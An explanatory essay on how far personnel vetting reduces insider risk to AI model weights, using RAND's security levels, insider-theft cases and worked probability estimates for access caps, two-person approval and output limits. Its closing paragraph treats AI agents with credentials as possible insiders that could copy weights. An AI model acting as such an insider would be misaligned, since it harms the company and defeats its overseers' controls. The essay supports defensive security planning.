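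Checks before hiring work best against infiltrators, because they have something to hide when they apply. Suppose people with a discoverable sign cause 70% of the harm from infiltrators and 20% of the harm from other insiders. If infiltrators account for 20% of all insider harm, people with a discoverable sign cause 30% of the total (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2), as in the middle case. If infiltrators account for 60%, that share rises to 50%, as in the high case.

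But the high case also assumes that investigators find 80% of the signs. Trained infiltrators prepare for checks, so a company that expects them to cause most of the harm should assume that investigators will find fewer. If investigators found 40% of the signs and the company acted on 90% of those, the plan would credit vetting with an 18% reduction in risk rather than 32%.

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) asked experts how easily different attackers could use people to get closer to a company's weights. The table shows their rough estimates of the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security.

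| Attacker | Bribing or persuading an employee | Extortion | Placing a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most capable criminal groups and similar attackers | 60–80% | 60–80% | Up to 20% |
| Leading state services, in a standard operation | 60–80% | 60–80% | 40–60% |
| The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

These figures are informed opinion, and opinions on such methods varied widely. Only two of the 32 people RAND interviewed were specialists in insider threats. If the estimates are roughly right, every attacker except the most capable states would find it easier to recruit or threaten an existing employee than to place a new one. Checks before hiring do the least to stop employees from being recruited or threatened later.

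RAND also explains why recruitment is easier than many people assume. Recruiters can pretend to work for someone else and choose a story that suits the target's beliefs. For example, they could tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that handing over files would help slow it down. The employee might never know that a foreign state was involved, so even an honest answer to a question about foreign contacts would not reveal it.

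### Adding deterrence and later checks

Deterrence and later checks should appear as separate lines in the plan, because they work at different times and rest on different evidence. If d is the share of harm that deterrence prevents, c the credit for checks before hiring and l the share of the remaining harm that later checks prevent, then

total reduction = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − c)(1 − l)

Suppose 20% of the harm that remains after hiring comes from people who develop a visible problem before they act. If later checks find 70% of those problems and the company responds in time to half of the ones found, later checks prevent 7% of the remaining harm. The middle row below uses that figure. These numbers are invented, as are the other values for deterrence and later checks.

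| Case | Deterrence | Checks before hiring | Later checks | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | 2.5% | 1% | about 3.5% |
| Middle | 5% | 11% | 7% | about 21% |
| High | 15% | 32% | 22% | about 55% |

The high total comes from multiplying optimistic guesses, and no study supports it. A cautious plan would enter zero for deterrence. The true effect is probably greater than zero, but nobody has measured it, and agencies most often claim it for the screening polygraph, which a company can't use.

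Later record searches deserve a small credit, since the largest government pilot removed only about 1 person in 10,000. Reports from colleagues may be worth more. According to a Defense Department study that RAND cites, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases in which employees were convicted of taking data. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports a much higher figure, 97%, from a study of computer sabotage. The difference is plausible because most of the saboteurs were already known to be disgruntled, whereas thieves have good reason to avoid attention. Neither figure measures how many loyal employees also worried their colleagues.

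Noticing warning signs also helps only if people report them and employers act on them. In the sabotage cases, the employers ignored the behaviour. Bunn and Sagan also describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and was later arrested in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He had called non-Muslim co-workers "infidels" and talked about a holy war, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported it.

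The plan should not count computer monitoring as part of vetting. If Google catches a thief through its upload logs, that success should count toward monitoring. Counting it toward vetting as well would make the plan look safer than it is.

### What RAND asks of vetting

RAND describes five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting model weights, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. It offers them as rough benchmarks rather than a formal standard. Vetting first appears at SL3, the first level meant to withstand insiders.

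| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Vetting | Examples of other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None listed | Limits on access, with a log of who used it |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | None listed | Weights kept on servers, with a check on copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Background checks for all staff; extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems | Caps on the number of people with access, two-person approval, limits on output, monitoring |
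| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | A reliability programme like the one for US nuclear weapons staff; occasional integrity tests | Limits on output built into hardware, a 24-hour wait before changes to the code that controls access |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Everything from SL4 | A completely isolated network; nobody may use the system alone |

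At SL4, the reliability programme covers people with direct access to the weights. It would include some employee monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND acknowledges that it is unclear how well integrity tests predict conduct, and justifies them with evidence that some forms deter misconduct. At SL5, RAND wants systems protected to the same standard as the most restricted US intelligence, but does not say whether staff would need government clearances. It adds bodyguards and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material, partly to make them harder to threaten or extort.

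The measures that RAND treats as most important against insiders at SL3 are reducing the number of people with access, making the weights hard to copy even for authorised users, and having independent layers of defence. Background checks are not among them. At most 100 people would be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code.

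Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. They also disagreed on whether limits on output would work without hindering research. Controls other than vetting therefore have drawbacks and uncertainties too, but a company can test many of them by trying to steal its own weights, and it can't test a background check that way.

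*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's successor to *Securing AI Model Weights*, covers the ideas behind a model, such as a more efficient way to train it, which the earlier report did not. It sets out a parallel scale of five levels. Programmes to detect insiders begin at the third level, and "government-standard personnel vetting" is among the measures for the top two, along with isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may need government help. The report describes what each level would probably require but does not recommend that every company reach it.

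Ideas are harder to protect than weights because an employee can remember them or give them away in conversation. The experts in the 2026 study rated human methods of obtaining ideas as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The central principle for Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is therefore compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. Vetting may deserve a larger share of the effort here because it has fewer technical alternatives, but that doesn't make it any better at identifying who will talk. Many employees who give ideas away will do so by accident, which a check on loyalty can't prevent.

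The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, another attempt to define the top security level, assumes state attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion and lists personnel vetting among its open questions.

### Is clearance-grade vetting worth having?

The case for government-standard vetting is strongest when the threat is infiltrators. Government investigators can draw on intelligence sources, which reportedly exposed Glenn Shriver's Chinese contacts. A company could have interviewed all of his friends without learning about those contacts.

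The value of access to government files depends mainly on how much of the harm from insiders infiltrators would do. Suppose again that 70% of infiltrators' harm comes from people with a discoverable sign. The company's own checks find 20% of the signs, government files raise that to 50%, and the company acts on 90% of what it learns. If infiltrators account for 20% of all insider harm, access to the files adds about 4 percentage points to the risk reduction credited to vetting. If they account for 60%, it adds about 11.

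That gain assumes that a state gives up when a company turns its candidate away, but a determined state could send others. If vetting stops each infiltrator half the time and a state sends three, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one gets in. But each attempt takes the state time and risks exposing its methods, so vetting may still discourage all but the most determined states.

Clearance-grade vetting could also make it harder for an AI company to hire and keep researchers. Rules that normally limit clearances to citizens would exclude many of them, and some eligible researchers might leave or never apply. Such vetting makes most sense for the few people who can copy weights or change the systems that protect them.

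Bunn and Sagan, who study nuclear security, warn managers not to rely on background checks, whatever the level of risk. They argue that the checks often miss signs of trouble, and that even a completely trustworthy employee can become a threat. One of their examples is Leonid Smirnov, a trusted, longtime employee of a Russian nuclear plant, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

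The 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland is an example of coercion. The vault would open only if two managers worked together, so the robbers took both managers' families hostage. They left with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. Vetting could not have removed the managers' wish to protect their families.

These failures don't show how often background checks fail, but they are enough to support the main claim that a manager can't treat a vetted employee as safe. Bunn and Sagan still consider screening important, and they are just as sceptical about relying on any single technical device. In one study they cite, researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tested, in about five minutes on average.

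Supporters of clearance-grade vetting can accept all of this. RAND itself combines strict vetting with many other controls. The practical disagreement is about how much freedom a company should give someone for passing. A company that relaxes approvals or monitoring for cleared staff could easily lose more security than the vetting added.

### Planning for one vetted traitor

A company should design its controls as if one fully vetted person with access to the weights is working for an adversary. Even in the high case, checks before hiring leave 68% of the expected harm. A single successful theft could also mean permanently losing control of the weights, because stolen weights can't be changed or withdrawn the way a leaked password can.

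Suppose 1,000 employees can copy the weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so for an adversary. The chance that at least one does is about 9.5%. Vetting that removes 11% of the risk lowers that chance to about 8.5%. Limiting access to 20 people who can make copies, as RAND suggests, lowers it to about 0.2%. A recruiter would then concentrate on those 20 people, but even if that made each of them ten times as likely to copy the weights for an adversary, the chance would be only about 2%.

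Requiring a second person's approval reduces the risk further. It would stop any insider who acts alone and can't deceive the second person. But Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes at guarded sites in which about 10% involved several insiders. The Northern Bank robbers also defeated a two-person rule by threatening both people. A plan might therefore assume that two-person approval stops about 90% of attempts. That is also a guess, since some of the thieves in the database may have had partners they didn't need.

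Limits on copying can slow down an insider whom nobody suspects. RAND suggests, for example, letting each approved researcher take 1 gigabyte of output a month from the server that holds the weights. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to secretly copy a 1,000-gigabyte model. A compressed or partial copy could still be useful, so RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. Copying a tenth of the model's size would still take more than eight years.

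The limit is much weaker if the traitor can use other people's accounts, as Edward Snowden did. With 50 accounts, taking the same 100 gigabytes would take two months, so the company also needs a limit on total output. At SL4, RAND suggests that all connections together should release no more than about 5% of the size of the weights a year, with the limit built into the hardware so that nobody can remove it by changing the software. At that rate, even the compressed copy would take two years.

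Security staff need the same treatment. Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts in one database of guarded non-nuclear sites, according to Bunn and Sagan. Hanssen searched FBI records for his name to see whether he was under investigation. A company that tests its defences should therefore ask what a guard, an administrator or the person who reviews the logs could do alone, and who would notice.

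The test should also include AI agents, because vetting people does not reduce the risk from software that holds passwords and can run code inside the company. The company can apply the same limits on access, copying and approvals to an agent's account as to an employee's, regardless of how much it trusts either one.
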